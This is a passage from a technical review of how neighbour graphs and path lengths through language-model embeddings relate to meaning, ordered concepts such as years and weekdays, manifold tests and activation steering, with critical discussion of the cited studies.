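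This interpretation is hard to test, because short paths within a group are also taken as a sign that the graph captures meaning. If both short and long paths between related words count in a model's favour, no result could count against it. Paths between unrelated groups were also longer in the 70B model, so its whole graph may be more stretched out. The ratio of path lengths within groups to those between groups would be a better measure.

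There are only two models, and they differ in more than size. The 7B model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and its graph uses a similarity cutoff of 0.095, about 6 standard deviations above the average for random vectors of that size. The 70B model's vectors have 8,192 numbers, and its graph's cutoff is 0.147, about 13 standard deviations above the average for random vectors of that size. A link therefore represents a different degree of closeness in each graph.

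The search method could also produce longer paths. Liu and colleagues define length as the number of links, but they search for the path with the smallest total of 1 − cos, which can have more links than the shortest path. A step to a spelling variant with a similarity of 0.8 adds only 0.2 to the total, so a path that includes it can still have the smallest total if its other links are slightly stronger. This would fit their observation that the 70B model's path from "bar" to "library" contains more variation in word forms.

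Hubs are a less likely explanation. The 7B model's links are distributed more unevenly, which should shorten its paths, but they also form more triangles, which should lengthen them. By the published figures, these effects almost cancel out, and the average token in either graph has about 5,900 two-link routes to tokens it has no direct link to.

Liu and colleagues' comparison with a cross-language map of meanings is more informative. The map covers 22 African languages, French and English, and it links two concepts if at least three of those languages use one word for both. Llama 2's vocabulary includes 75 of the map's concepts, and the map has 37 links among them. The 7B graph has 293 links among the same 75 words, including 21 of the map's 37. The 70B graph has 130 links, including 14 of the map's.

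Of the 2,775 possible pairs of the 75 words, 1.3% are on the map. Among linked pairs, the share was 7.2% in the 7B graph and 10.8% in the 70B graph, or about five and eight times chance. The graphs' links are therefore more likely than random pairs to match a relation that linguists established without the model, but about nine in ten are not on the map. The 70B graph also contains fewer of the map's links in total than the 7B graph.

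### When context changes a word's type

Input embeddings cannot show how a word's meaning shifts from one sentence to another. In *A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings*, Chen and Yavaş (2026) built graphs in which each point is one occurrence of a noun. They studied coercion, which occurs when a sentence requires a different type of thing than the noun names. For example, "finished" in "I finished the pizza" requires an activity, but a pizza is food.

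Chen and Yavaş collected 1,589 sentences with nouns of ten types, such as animal, food, human and location. The noun's type matched the context in 1,410 of them, and 81 were cases of coercion. They made the vectors with BERT, an older model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, by averaging each noun's activations over the last four layers. They then linked each occurrence to its ten nearest neighbours, leaving out other occurrences of the same noun.

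In matching sentences, 63% of the neighbours had the noun's own type. In coercion sentences this fell to 50%, while 17% had the type the context called for, compared with about 4% for each of the eight other types, so the context did have an effect. But the share with the noun's own type also fell to 49% in sentences that would accept almost any noun, so a fall in this share is not by itself a sign of coercion. When Chen and Yavaş hid the noun from BERT in the coercion sentences, only 18% of the neighbours had the noun's type, and 36% had the type the context called for.

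A second version of BERT, which had received extra training on broad categories of meaning, raised the share in matching sentences from 63% to 81%. This is expected, because its training labels closely match the types the study measured. One of the biggest changes was for "student". In the ordinary BERT graph, only 9% of its neighbours were human, and most of the neighbours were occurrences of "classroom" and "school". After the extra training, all of them were human. With the noun hidden, "elephant" had neighbours such as "omelette" and "explosion", probably because all three follow "an". A link between activations can therefore mean that two words name the same kind of thing, appear in the same situations, or follow the same article. Chen and Yavaş used only k = 10, so it is unknown how far the percentages depend on that choice.

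### Does path length match human judgement?

Distances between embeddings agree to some extent with people's ratings of word pairs. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared such ratings with the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B at 339 stages of training in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. The agreement came close to its final level early in training, within 10,000 steps. It was much stronger for similarity, as between "cup" and "mug", than for relatedness, as between "cup" and "coffee". The study compared pairs of vectors directly and did not trace any paths.

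The evidence on path length comes from networks of human word associations. Kenett, Levi and colleagues (2017), in *The semantic distance task*, asked people whether two words were related and measured how long they took to answer. As the path between two words grew to four links, people answered more slowly and called fewer pairs related. Beyond four links, they answered faster again and mostly called the words unrelated. Recall was also poorer when paths were longer. Path length predicted the answers better than two older measures based on word counts.

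In *Distant Concept Connectivity in Network-Based and Spatial Word Representations*, Kumar, Balota and Steyvers (2019) repeated the experiment in English with 80 participants and added a comparison with word2vec. Their networks covered 5,018 words. The simplest network linked two words if at least two people had given one as their first association with the other. Its average path length was 3.04, almost the same as the 3.03 for a random graph with the same number of words and links. The average is therefore not evidence of how people organise words, but differences between individual pairs could still be informative.

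To test this without asking about meaning, Kumar and colleagues showed 39 students a word for 120 milliseconds, followed by a second word that gradually became visible. The students identified the second word faster when it was close to the first in the network, an effect known as priming. Word length, frequency and similar properties explained 13.3% of the variation in identification times. Adding path length in the simplest network raised this to 22.2%, and accounting for the direction of the associations raised it to 26.0%. Adding the word2vec cosine similarity of the two words instead of path length raised it to 28.0%.

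A third network, which linked words with similar patterns of associations, reached 27.0%, although its individual paths could be very odd. For example, "tiger" and "stripes" were 37 links apart in it but only one link apart in the simplest network. Kumar and colleagues had chosen the word pairs by their distance in this network, which may have favoured it. Kumar, Balota and Steyvers (2020) used the same three kinds of network to study priming further in *Distant Connectivity and Multiple-Step Priming in Large-Scale Semantic Networks*.

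Paths sometimes show relations that a direct comparison misses. "Boxing" and "splinter" have a word2vec similarity of −0.02, but two links connect them through "pain". However, all of these paths run through associations that people supplied, so they are not evidence that paths through a language model's embeddings match human judgement. Testing that would require repeating the experiments with distances from an embedding graph. Such a study should also include direct cosine similarity, which did at least as well as any path length in Kumar and colleagues' priming test.

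### What word counts already explain

Khatir and colleagues also applied their method to GloVe, whose vectors come from counts of which words occur near each other, and again found communities of names and places. One held 575 words, mostly American female names, of which the database confirmed 84%. Another held 522 words for American places, with 67% confirmed. At k = 6, 69% of GloVe's communities had a counterpart in ALBERT that shared more than half of their members. Such categories can therefore be obtained without a language model, although Khatir and colleagues consider GloVe's groups to be of lower quality.

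Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, asked whether word counts can also explain hierarchies, such as the one in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. For words i and j, they calculated

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M is 0 if the words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict. On average it fell with the number of steps d between the words in WordNet's hierarchy, roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). By this curve, words one step apart occur together 1.8 times as often as chance would predict, words two steps apart 1.18 times, and words three steps apart 1.05 times.

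Nava and Wyart then derived the form of vectors built from these values. If M depends only on d, swapping two matching branches of the hierarchy leaves M unchanged. Along each main direction of variation, the two branches therefore either have the same positions or lie on opposite sides. The broadest divisions come first because they affect the most words, so one direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers.

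They tested this on many 15-word hierarchies. The main directions in both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched the predicted ones far better than when the words were shuffled. The theory also reproduced a pattern that Park and colleagues had explained by its usefulness to the model, in which the vector for "bird" is roughly the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it. Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone have nearly the same property.

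These results show that word counts are enough to produce the pattern, but they do not prove that Gemma acquired it that way. The theory describes word2vec, and Nava and Wyart leave extending it to language model training as an open problem. They also excluded ambiguous words, for which context matters most. Their statement that the geometry may be useful but "is not driven by" its function is therefore stronger than their evidence for Gemma.

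If a graph of input embeddings groups birds together, that is not evidence that the model has a concept of a bird or any special mechanism for categories, because a table of word counts would probably yield a similar group. The model did learn the grouping from text, in the sense that training produced the vectors. Wang's theorem is consistent with this. It suggests that clustering learned vectors can recover groups of tokens, but it defines those groups by the contexts in which the tokens occur. To show that the model has learned more than word counts, a researcher could build a second graph from counts, with the same vocabulary and linking rule, and study the links that appear only in the model's graph.

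Bounias and Ploux came close to this comparison with their two graphs of French word groups. The graphs agreed on a group's closest ten or fifteen neighbours but differed on more distant ones. Among about 1,100 groups around "ice floe, melt", the correlation between distance in the co-occurrence graph and similarity in CamemBERT was only −0.14, whereas full agreement would give a strongly negative value. Part of the model's wider structure therefore does not come from the word counts in that collection. That part isn't necessarily knowledge that the counts lack, because CamemBERT was trained on other texts and its vectors lie in a narrow cone.

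Papadimitriou and Prince found that the most frequent words completely lose the arrangement of their random starting vectors during training, while less frequent words keep traces of it to the end. A link between two rare tokens may therefore come partly from those starting vectors rather than from training.

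## Paths through ordered concepts such as years and colours

Years, dates and hues have an order or shape that people know without looking at a model, so a researcher can check a path against it. A path from 1920 to 1980 should pass through the years between them in order, whereas there is no agreed correct path from "quail" to "bowl". If the vectors for such an ordered concept also lie along a smooth curve, the length of a path estimates the geodesic distance between its endpoints, which is the length of the shortest route along the curve.

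### Why straight lines misjudge a bent curve

Suppose ten vectors of length 1 lie 30 degrees apart on three quarters of a circle and represent the years 1900, 1910, ..., 1990. The straight-line distance from 1900 is 0.52 to 1910, 1.41 to 1930 and 2.00 to 1960. It then falls to 1.41 for 1990, because the curve bends back towards its start. 1990 is therefore as close to 1900 as 1930 is, by either straight-line distance or cosine similarity.

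The curve hardly bends between adjacent decades, so the straight line from one to the next is only 1% shorter than the arc. A distance threshold of 0.6 links only adjacent decades, so the path from 1900 to 1990 has nine links and is 4.66 long, compared with 4.71 along the curve. The path from 1900 to 1930 is 1.55 long, a third of the length to 1990, which matches the ratio of 30 years to 90.

In *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) turned this idea into an algorithm called Isomap. It builds a neighbour graph, weights each link by its straight-line length, and uses the length of the shortest path between two points to estimate their geodesic distance. It then draws a map whose straight-line distances match these estimates as closely as possible. The standard example is the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral,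 where points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet.

A second example used 698 pictures of a face, each a vector of 4,096 brightness values. The three coordinates of Isomap's map correlated with how far the face turned left or right (0.99), how far it turned up or down (0.90), and the direction of the light (0.92), although the algorithm had no information about any of these.

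The number of points needed for the path lengths to approach the geodesic distances depends on how sharply the manifold bends, how close separate parts of it come to each other, and how evenly the points cover it.

A single wrong link can make many paths too short. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 links 1900 directly to 1990, and the path between them shrinks from 4.66 to 1.41. A very low threshold breaks the graph into pieces. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, added slight noise to the Swiss roll and found that a threshold that had worked without the noise produced a badly folded map. They argued that choosing the right threshold requires knowing the shape in advance, which is what the algorithm is supposed to discover.

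Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford showed in their published reply that lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.6 was enough. A researcher can find a suitable range by plotting, for each threshold, how many points fall outside the largest component and how badly the map fits the path lengths. This worked for noise up to about 12% of the gap between layers with 1,000 points, and up to 20% with 2,000 points. The method resolves the objection for mild noise, but with more noise there may be no threshold that avoids both problems. A study of path lengths should therefore report the range of thresholds or values of k over which they stay stable.

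### A feature as a set with a distance

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out when path lengths between a model's vectors should match distances between concepts. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. For the years 1900 to 1999, the distance could be the number of years between two values. For days of the year, it could be the number of days by the shorter way round the calendar, so that 31 December is one day from 1 January. A feature that can only be present or absent is a set with a single value.

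The first of the argument's two hypotheses is that each value z has its own unit vector φ(z), which changes continuously with z. The vectors for a range of years then form a curve that never crosses itself, and those for a cycle form a closed loop, but either may bend and stretch in any way.

The second hypothesis restricts the stretching. For values that are close together, the cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

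cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²),

where g is a smooth function that decreases at 0. The demanding part is that the same g applies everywhere, so 1910 and 1911 must be as similar as 1990 and 1991. The hypothesis places no condition on distant pairs.

For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²).

Every vector has a similarity of 1 to itself, so g(0) = 1. For small d, g(d²) is therefore about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at 0, a negative number. Substituting this gives a squared distance of about −2g′(0)d², and taking the square root gives

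‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d.

The length of each short step along the curve is approximately the length of the step in the concept multiplied by the same constant. The error in each step shrinks faster than the step itself, so the total error vanishes as the steps get shorter. This proves the theorem that the length of any path on the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path in the feature.

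In the example with ten decades, one year spans 3 degrees, or 0.0524 radians. The cosine similarity is cos(0.0524d), which is about 1 − 0.00137d² for small d. The slope g′(0) is −0.00137, so the constant is √0.00274, or 0.0524. The path over ninety years therefore has length 90 × 0.0524 = 4.71, the same as the arc.

The theorem does not specify which distance a model uses. Path lengths on any smooth curve match the distances perfectly if the researcher defines distance as length along that curve, so a match is informative only if the researcher has other reasons for choosing that distance.

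Work by Karkada and colleagues gives some reason to expect the second hypothesis to hold roughly. They found that how often two months or two years occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. In simple word embeddings, the dot product of two such words then also depends on the interval, roughly as exp(−d/σ), where d is the interval and σ is a constant. The years therefore form a curve made up of waves, with slow waves bending the whole curve and faster ones adding ripples.

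Taken literally, however, this formula conflicts with the smoothness that the theorem needs. The squared distance between two nearby years would be about 2d/σ instead of a multiple of d². Halving every step would double the number of steps but shorten each one by a factor of only 1.4, so the path's length would grow without limit as the steps shrank. Removing the fastest ripples avoids this, so path lengths can depend on how many dimensions a researcher keeps.

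### Tests on colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three sets of vectors. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They gave it sentences that each name a colour, and, separately, dates from "1st January" to "31st December". For years, they used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They built a k-nearest-neighbour graph for each set, using the smallest k that made the graph connected.

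The graph for years used k = 10. Modell and colleagues ranked the activations by the length of their path from the average vector for 1900, and the ranking almost matched chronological order. The Spearman rank correlation was over 0.99. The Kendall correlation, which compares the order of every pair, was 0.97, so about 98.5% of pairs were in the right order.

The theorem makes a stronger prediction, that path lengths are proportional to distances:

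| Concept | Assumed distance | Correlation with path length (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Years | difference in years | no regular linear relationship |
| Years | difference in log(2019 − year) | 0.99 |
| Dates | days, the shorter way round the calendar | 0.97 |
| Colours | angle between hues on the colour wheel | match "weakly plausible" |

A linear scale of years failed this test because recent years took up more of the curve, even though the years were in nearly perfect order. Modell and colleagues therefore tried a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the halfway point between 1900 and 1999 is about 1970.

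They chose this scale after the first one had failed, which weakens the evidence, since any curve in the right order fits some scale. But the scale is a logarithm whose reference year comes from the model's release, so little could be adjusted to improve the fit, and other work has also found logarithmic scales. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how seven models represent durations from one day to 500 years. They used a probe to find a direction in the activations that separates short from long durations. Positions along it closely followed the logarithm of the duration, with an average R² of 0.905 to 0.954, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also cite a study by Li and colleagues (2025), in which models' similarity ratings for calendar years were compressed logarithmically around a reference year. The symmetry that Karkada and colleagues describe does not explain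 this stretching, because it treats equal intervals alike throughout the century.

Path lengths can also correlate highly with actual differences even when the concepts are unevenly spaced. If the years lay exactly on the logarithmic scale, their path lengths would still correlate at about 0.93 with plain differences in years. Dates could therefore be somewhat unevenly spaced despite their correlation of 0.97. Paths did work better than direct comparison for dates, because path lengths stayed roughly proportional to the number of days, while cosine similarity did not match the calendar for distant pairs.

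Colours may fit less well because they differ in more than hue. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes colours in a language model as lying on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as a further dimension. If OpenAI's model has a similar arrangement, a circle of hues doesn't capture all of the distance between two colours.

A graph adds more when the curve is more bent. Gupta and Shenk drew a smooth curve through the average activations for ten durations and divided its length by the straight-line distance between its ends. This ratio is 1 for a straight line and 3.3 for three quarters of a circle. In the models, it was above 1.5 in early layers and came close to 1 in the middle layers, where a path would add little to a direct comparison.

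### What the researchers did before building the graphs

Each of these graphs covers a concept that the researchers chose in advance. For the graph of years, Modell and colleagues kept only the tokens that name years of the twentieth century. To separate these years from everything else in the activations, they also used SAE features that Engels and colleagues had already linked to them. For the graph of colours, they removed dull and very bright shades, names that also refer to things such as fruits or gemstones, and some outliers.

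Modell and colleagues reduced the text embeddings to the few directions with the most variation, because the fit to a simple distance usually depended on this reduction. The discarded directions often had a clear structure too. They also report that researchers often have to delete wrong links by hand before the path lengths become reasonable.

The graph recovered the known order of the years. This was a real test, because the years could have come out in the wrong order, but it is not evidence that a path through unselected vectors follows any order.

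A concept is harder to isolate when the activations also encode much other information. Songs, films and books differ in far more than their release dates, so the nearest neighbour of a song's activation may well be another song by the same artist, whatever its year. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, therefore replaced the neighbour graph with a probe that uses known dates. The probe searches for functions of the date that a linear formula can predict from the activations, and then for the directions that encode them. With 29,503 works released from 1950 to 2020, half of them reserved for testing, it found a curve for time in Llama 2 7B along which the decades are roughly separable. The method needs labels, and possibly tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

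### When the curve has gaps

A smooth curve through a few points may pass through regions where no text's vector lies. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, where the seven average vectors form a ring in calendar order. Naming the hour moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring were continuous, late on Monday might instead lie between Monday and Tuesday. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved a day's vector about as far as naming the hour did.

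Sentences that left the day uncertain moved the vector towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. Gupta and colleagues also looked at 32,799 web page excerpts that each end in the name of a day. The vectors for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifts all seven days together. After they subtracted this common shift, the vectors formed seven separate clusters.

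A path from Monday through Tuesday to Wednesday follows the calendar, but a point halfway along one of its links has no known meaning. This fits the first hypothesis of Modell and colleagues, under which a feature with seven values gives seven separate points. Years and colours may differ, since days of the week are discrete to begin with. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) changes activations along curves for weekdays, months, ages and letters to test whether a model uses such curves.

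### A test on whole vocabularies

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether all of a model's input embeddings lie on one smooth manifold by counting how many tokens lie within a radius r of a given token. Doubling r doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d on a manifold with d dimensions. If r is small enough that the manifold is nearly flat within that radius, a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

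This can happen, for example, when the points lie on two crossing lines. For a point on one line, the number of points within radius r at first grows in proportion to r. When the radius reaches the other line, points from both lines are counted and the slope rises. Although each line is a manifold, the two together are not, because of the point where they cross.

A more lenient version of the test allows the structure to look different at two scales, which Robinson and colleagues model as a fibre bundle. On a narrow strip of paper, for example, the count grows with r² until the radius reaches the edges, and roughly with r after that. The slope may therefore fall as r grows, and only a rise leads to a rejection. These are the numbers of tokens that each test rejected:

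| Model | Tokens | Manifold | Fibre bundle, small radius | Fibre bundle, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

With a p-value cutoff of 0.001, the manifold test rejected only about 0.1% of each vocabulary. If that cutoff applied to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other two models, not far below the actual numbers. Robinson and colleagues state that their smallest p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, multiplying the smallest p-value in each model by the number of tokens would still give about 0.01 or less. At least one rejection per model is probably real, but the counts alone do not show that irregular tokens are common.

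The estimated dimensions are broader evidence against a single manifold. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at small radii the estimate was 2 or less for a quarter of Pythia's tokens and 235 or more for another quarter. Some of this variation may be an artefact, since Quemy found that very short vectors can distort dimension estimates.

If a test rejects the hypothesis that the embeddings form a smooth manifold near a token, we can't justify treating path length there as geodesic distance. Isomap guarantees that the two match only on a smooth manifold with limited bending. Where two parts of the space cross, a tiny change in the vectors can move the shortest path to a different branch. Robinson and colleagues warn that geodesic distances between tokens can be very unstable and may not correlate with distance in meaning.

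A few irregular tokens could affect many paths if they lie where parts of the vocabulary join. In Mistral-7B, ":" and "ly" look like pinch points, narrow places that a path from one side to the other would have to pass through. But a rejection does not prove that there is a crossing or a pinch point, because the manifold may bend more sharply than the test assumes. The lack of a rejection does not show that a token's surroundings are smooth, either.

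### Why both results can hold

Modell and colleagues tested one concept at a time, after separating it from everything else in the vectors, whereas Robinson and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary, including fragments, punctuation and words with several meanings. A vocabulary can contain many smooth curves without being a manifold, just as two crossing lines are each smooth but do not form a manifold together.

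This selection probably matters more than the difference between activations and input embeddings. Khatir and colleagues found that years are also well ordered in input embeddings, yet "1990" is one of the 54 tokens that the manifold test rejected in Pythia-6.9B. Its closest neighbours may well be other years, with unrelated numbers and fragments counted only at a larger radius. A graph restricted to years would exclude those unrelated tokens.

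It would be hard to settle the matter with the counting test on years alone, because a century with one vector per year has only 100 points, too few to measure reliably how the count grows with the radius. Checking the order and the scale, as Modell and colleagues did, is more practical for such small sets.

If a graph of years passes these checks, a researcher can interpret the length of the path from 1920 to 1980 as a distance in time, on whatever scale the model uses. In a graph of the whole vocabulary, the shortest path between the same two tokens may pass through a hub that is not a year, and its length then cannot be interpreted as a distance in time.

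## Whether the model's behaviour follows the paths

A graph can put the years in the right order even if the model never uses that order. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by steering, which means changing the model's activations. They run the model on a prompt, replace the activation at one layer with a point on the path, and let the remaining layers compute the next-token probabilities. They then repeat this for successive points on the path. If the model uses the arrangement, a path from Monday to Thursday should make "Monday" the most probable answer at first, then "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday".

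### Straight lines between token embeddings

In an early version of the test, Watkins (2024), in *Mapping the semantic void II*, prompted GPT-J, an older open model, to define points on the straight line between two tokens' input embeddings. The prompt was "A typical definition of … would be", with the point in place of a token's embedding. Ten tokens gave 45 pairs, and Watkins divided the line between each pair into ten steps. From "radio" to "laundry", the first six definitions were about broadcasting. The seventh was "a place where people go to buy or sell things", and the last four were about washing clothes.

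Most pairs had a sharp border about halfway between them, with no intermediate concept, but a few had blends. For example, GPT-J defined a point between "Laos" and "trumpet" as an instrument of the trumpet family used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

Sharp borders are unsurprising because, as Schmidt noticed, the word nearest the midpoint is almost always one of the two endpoints. The midpoints are also closer to the mean of all embeddings, at a distance of about 0.7, than the tokens themselves, at about 1. GPT-J's definition at the mean was "a person who is not a member of a group", and similar phrases appeared at the border between several pairs. These definitions probably reflect closeness to the mean rather than a concept between the two tokens. A better test would keep the path in regions where the model's activations normally lie.

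### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and averaged it over all prompts with the same answer. For example, the average for Wednesday includes the prompts asking for two days after Monday and three days after Sunday.

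They then kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays and months, they used a closed curve and ordered the points by their angles around the ring in the two main directions. For letters and ages, they used an open curve and supplied the known order.

They fitted a second curve through the model's average outputs. An output here is a list of probabilities, with one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance,

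d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²).

If the two curves have the same shape, distances along one should be proportional to distances along the other. The table gives the correlation of distances along the output curve with two kinds of distance between activations:

| Task | Prompts | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
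| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers supplied the order in which both curves run through the answers, so if the steps are about equally long, distance along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps. Replacing the ages with 91 random vectors would probably also give a correlation close to 1. For weekdays and months, the order came from the activations and matched the calendar, but even there the correlations don't show that the model uses the curve.

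To test whether the model's behaviour follows the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model between up to 50 pairs of answers in each task. They placed the activation at 50 points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curved path, the probability moved through neighbouring answers in order. Along the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent answers, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

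The jumps suggest that the ring of weekdays isn't flat and probably bends through further dimensions. On a flat ring with a radius of 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday but 0.97 from Monday and Thursday. If the output depended only on the nearest average, even a straight line from Monday to Thursday across a flat ring would therefore pass through the days in order.

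### Naturalness and the reverse experiment

To compare the paths numerically, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output p lay from the nearest point q on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance

−ln Σ √(p_i q_i),

which is 0 if the two outputs are identical. The sum over the 50 points is their measure of how unnatural a path is.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 successive outputs along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The search had no information about the activation curve. It started from a straight line and adjusted the path until the model's outputs matched the chosen ones as closely as possible. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, using R², where 1 means a perfect match.

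| Task | Unnaturalness, curve | Unnaturalness, straight line | R², path found by search | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight lines were 2.8 times as unnatural as the curves. For weekdays the absolute difference is small. Spread over 50 points, the figures correspond to a typical overlap Σ √(p_i q_i) of 0.99 on the curve and 0.98 on the straight line. For ages the difference is larger, with overlaps of 0.90 and 0.76.

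The comparison also has a confound. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 main components of the activation and left the rest as the prompt had produced it, while steering along the straight line replaced the whole activation. Some of the straight line's unnatural outputs may come from losing the rest of the activation. The measure is also biased towards the curve, because the output curve runs through mixtures of adjacent days. A mixture of Monday and Tuesday therefore counts as natural whether or not any prompt produces it. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters of weekday activations, which is a reason to doubt that activations normally fall in the regions between the days.

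The reverse experiment avoids the first problem, because its straight line lies within the same 64 components. In all four tasks the search bent the path towards the activation curve, which is the best evidence in the study that the curve matters to the output. The path matches the curve only partly, especially for ages. The search was also limited to the 32 main components, which kept it close to directions that ordinary activations use, and the R² does not measure differences in directions where the curve does not extend.

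### Could a neighbour graph have found the curve?

Wurgaft and colleagues used the correct answers to compute the averages that gave them the curve. They note that a method that didn't need those answers would make the approach much more widely applicable. They also chose concepts with a simple, known order that appears directly in the next token. Nobody knows whether something like flattery or refusal has a comparable curve.

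In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to work without labels for individual prompts on the same four tasks. One of their variants starts from a neighbour graph of activations. It measures how differently random walks spread from each pair of points in the graph, then trains a small network to map activations to positions whose straight-line distances match these graph distances. The shortest paths under the learned distance looked sensible, because they curved towards regions with many activations and kept their shape when the researchers reworded the prompts. However, the paper describes this variant as "inert" for steering.

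A second variant learned from distances between the model's outputs instead of from the graph, and reliably steered the model to the intended answer. Its outputs were more natural than those of the older methods for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. This variant replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, whereas the graph variant replaced only 64 components, so the two differ in more than what they learned from. But the labelled curve also used 64 components and worked, so the number of components alone is unlikely to explain the graph variant's failure. A path can therefore follow the data smoothly and still be useless for controlling the output.

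### Graphs that exist only in the prompt

For most concepts, nobody knows which graph a model should have. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, avoided this problem by inventing a graph. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over the grid, which is a long list in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before. The model's task was to continue the list with a valid neighbour. Training text cannot contain this arrangement, so if it appears in the activations, it must have come from the prompt.

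To track the arrangement, they averaged each word's recent activations and computed the Dirichlet energy, the sum of ‖h_i − h_j‖² over all linked pairs of words, where h_i is the average for word i. The energy falls when the averages for linked words move closer together. As the walk grew longer, the energy fell and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The averages formed a recognisable grid when plotted along their two directions of greatest variation. Rings and hexagonal grids gave similar results.

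When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the ordinary calendar ring stayed in the first two principal components of the model's activations, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions came to follow the new ring, even though it accounted for less of the variation. A neighbour graph built from the full activations might well have shown only the calendar ring, because the components with the most variation contribute most to the distances.

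They also tested whether the arrangement affects predictions. They shifted the last word's activation along the two or three main directions to the position of another word, and checked whether the top prediction was now a neighbour of that other word:

| Graph | Two directions | Three directions | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Square grid | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Hexagonal grid | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

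Shifting the activation by a random vector had almost no effect. Park and colleagues call the causal relationship strong but incomplete.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended this from single moves to whole paths. They used a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder, with walks of 2,048 words. They then fitted a curved surface through the averages, using each word's known coordinates. Steering along one dimension of the surface moved the output step by step through the words of a row or column and barely changed its position in the other dimension. Steering along straight lines again made the output jump.

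### A map or a by-product of copying?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026, ICLR Blogposts) proposes a simpler explanation. An induction circuit copies earlier pairs of tokens. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit makes "bird" more likely after the next "apple". In a random walk, every such prediction is valid, so the model can succeed without a map of the grid.

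The circuit needs two kinds of attention head, components that carry information between positions in the text. Previous-token heads add information about each token to the position after it, and induction heads use this information to find which token followed the current one earlier in the text. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The grid remained when the induction heads were switched off, but not when the previous-token heads were.

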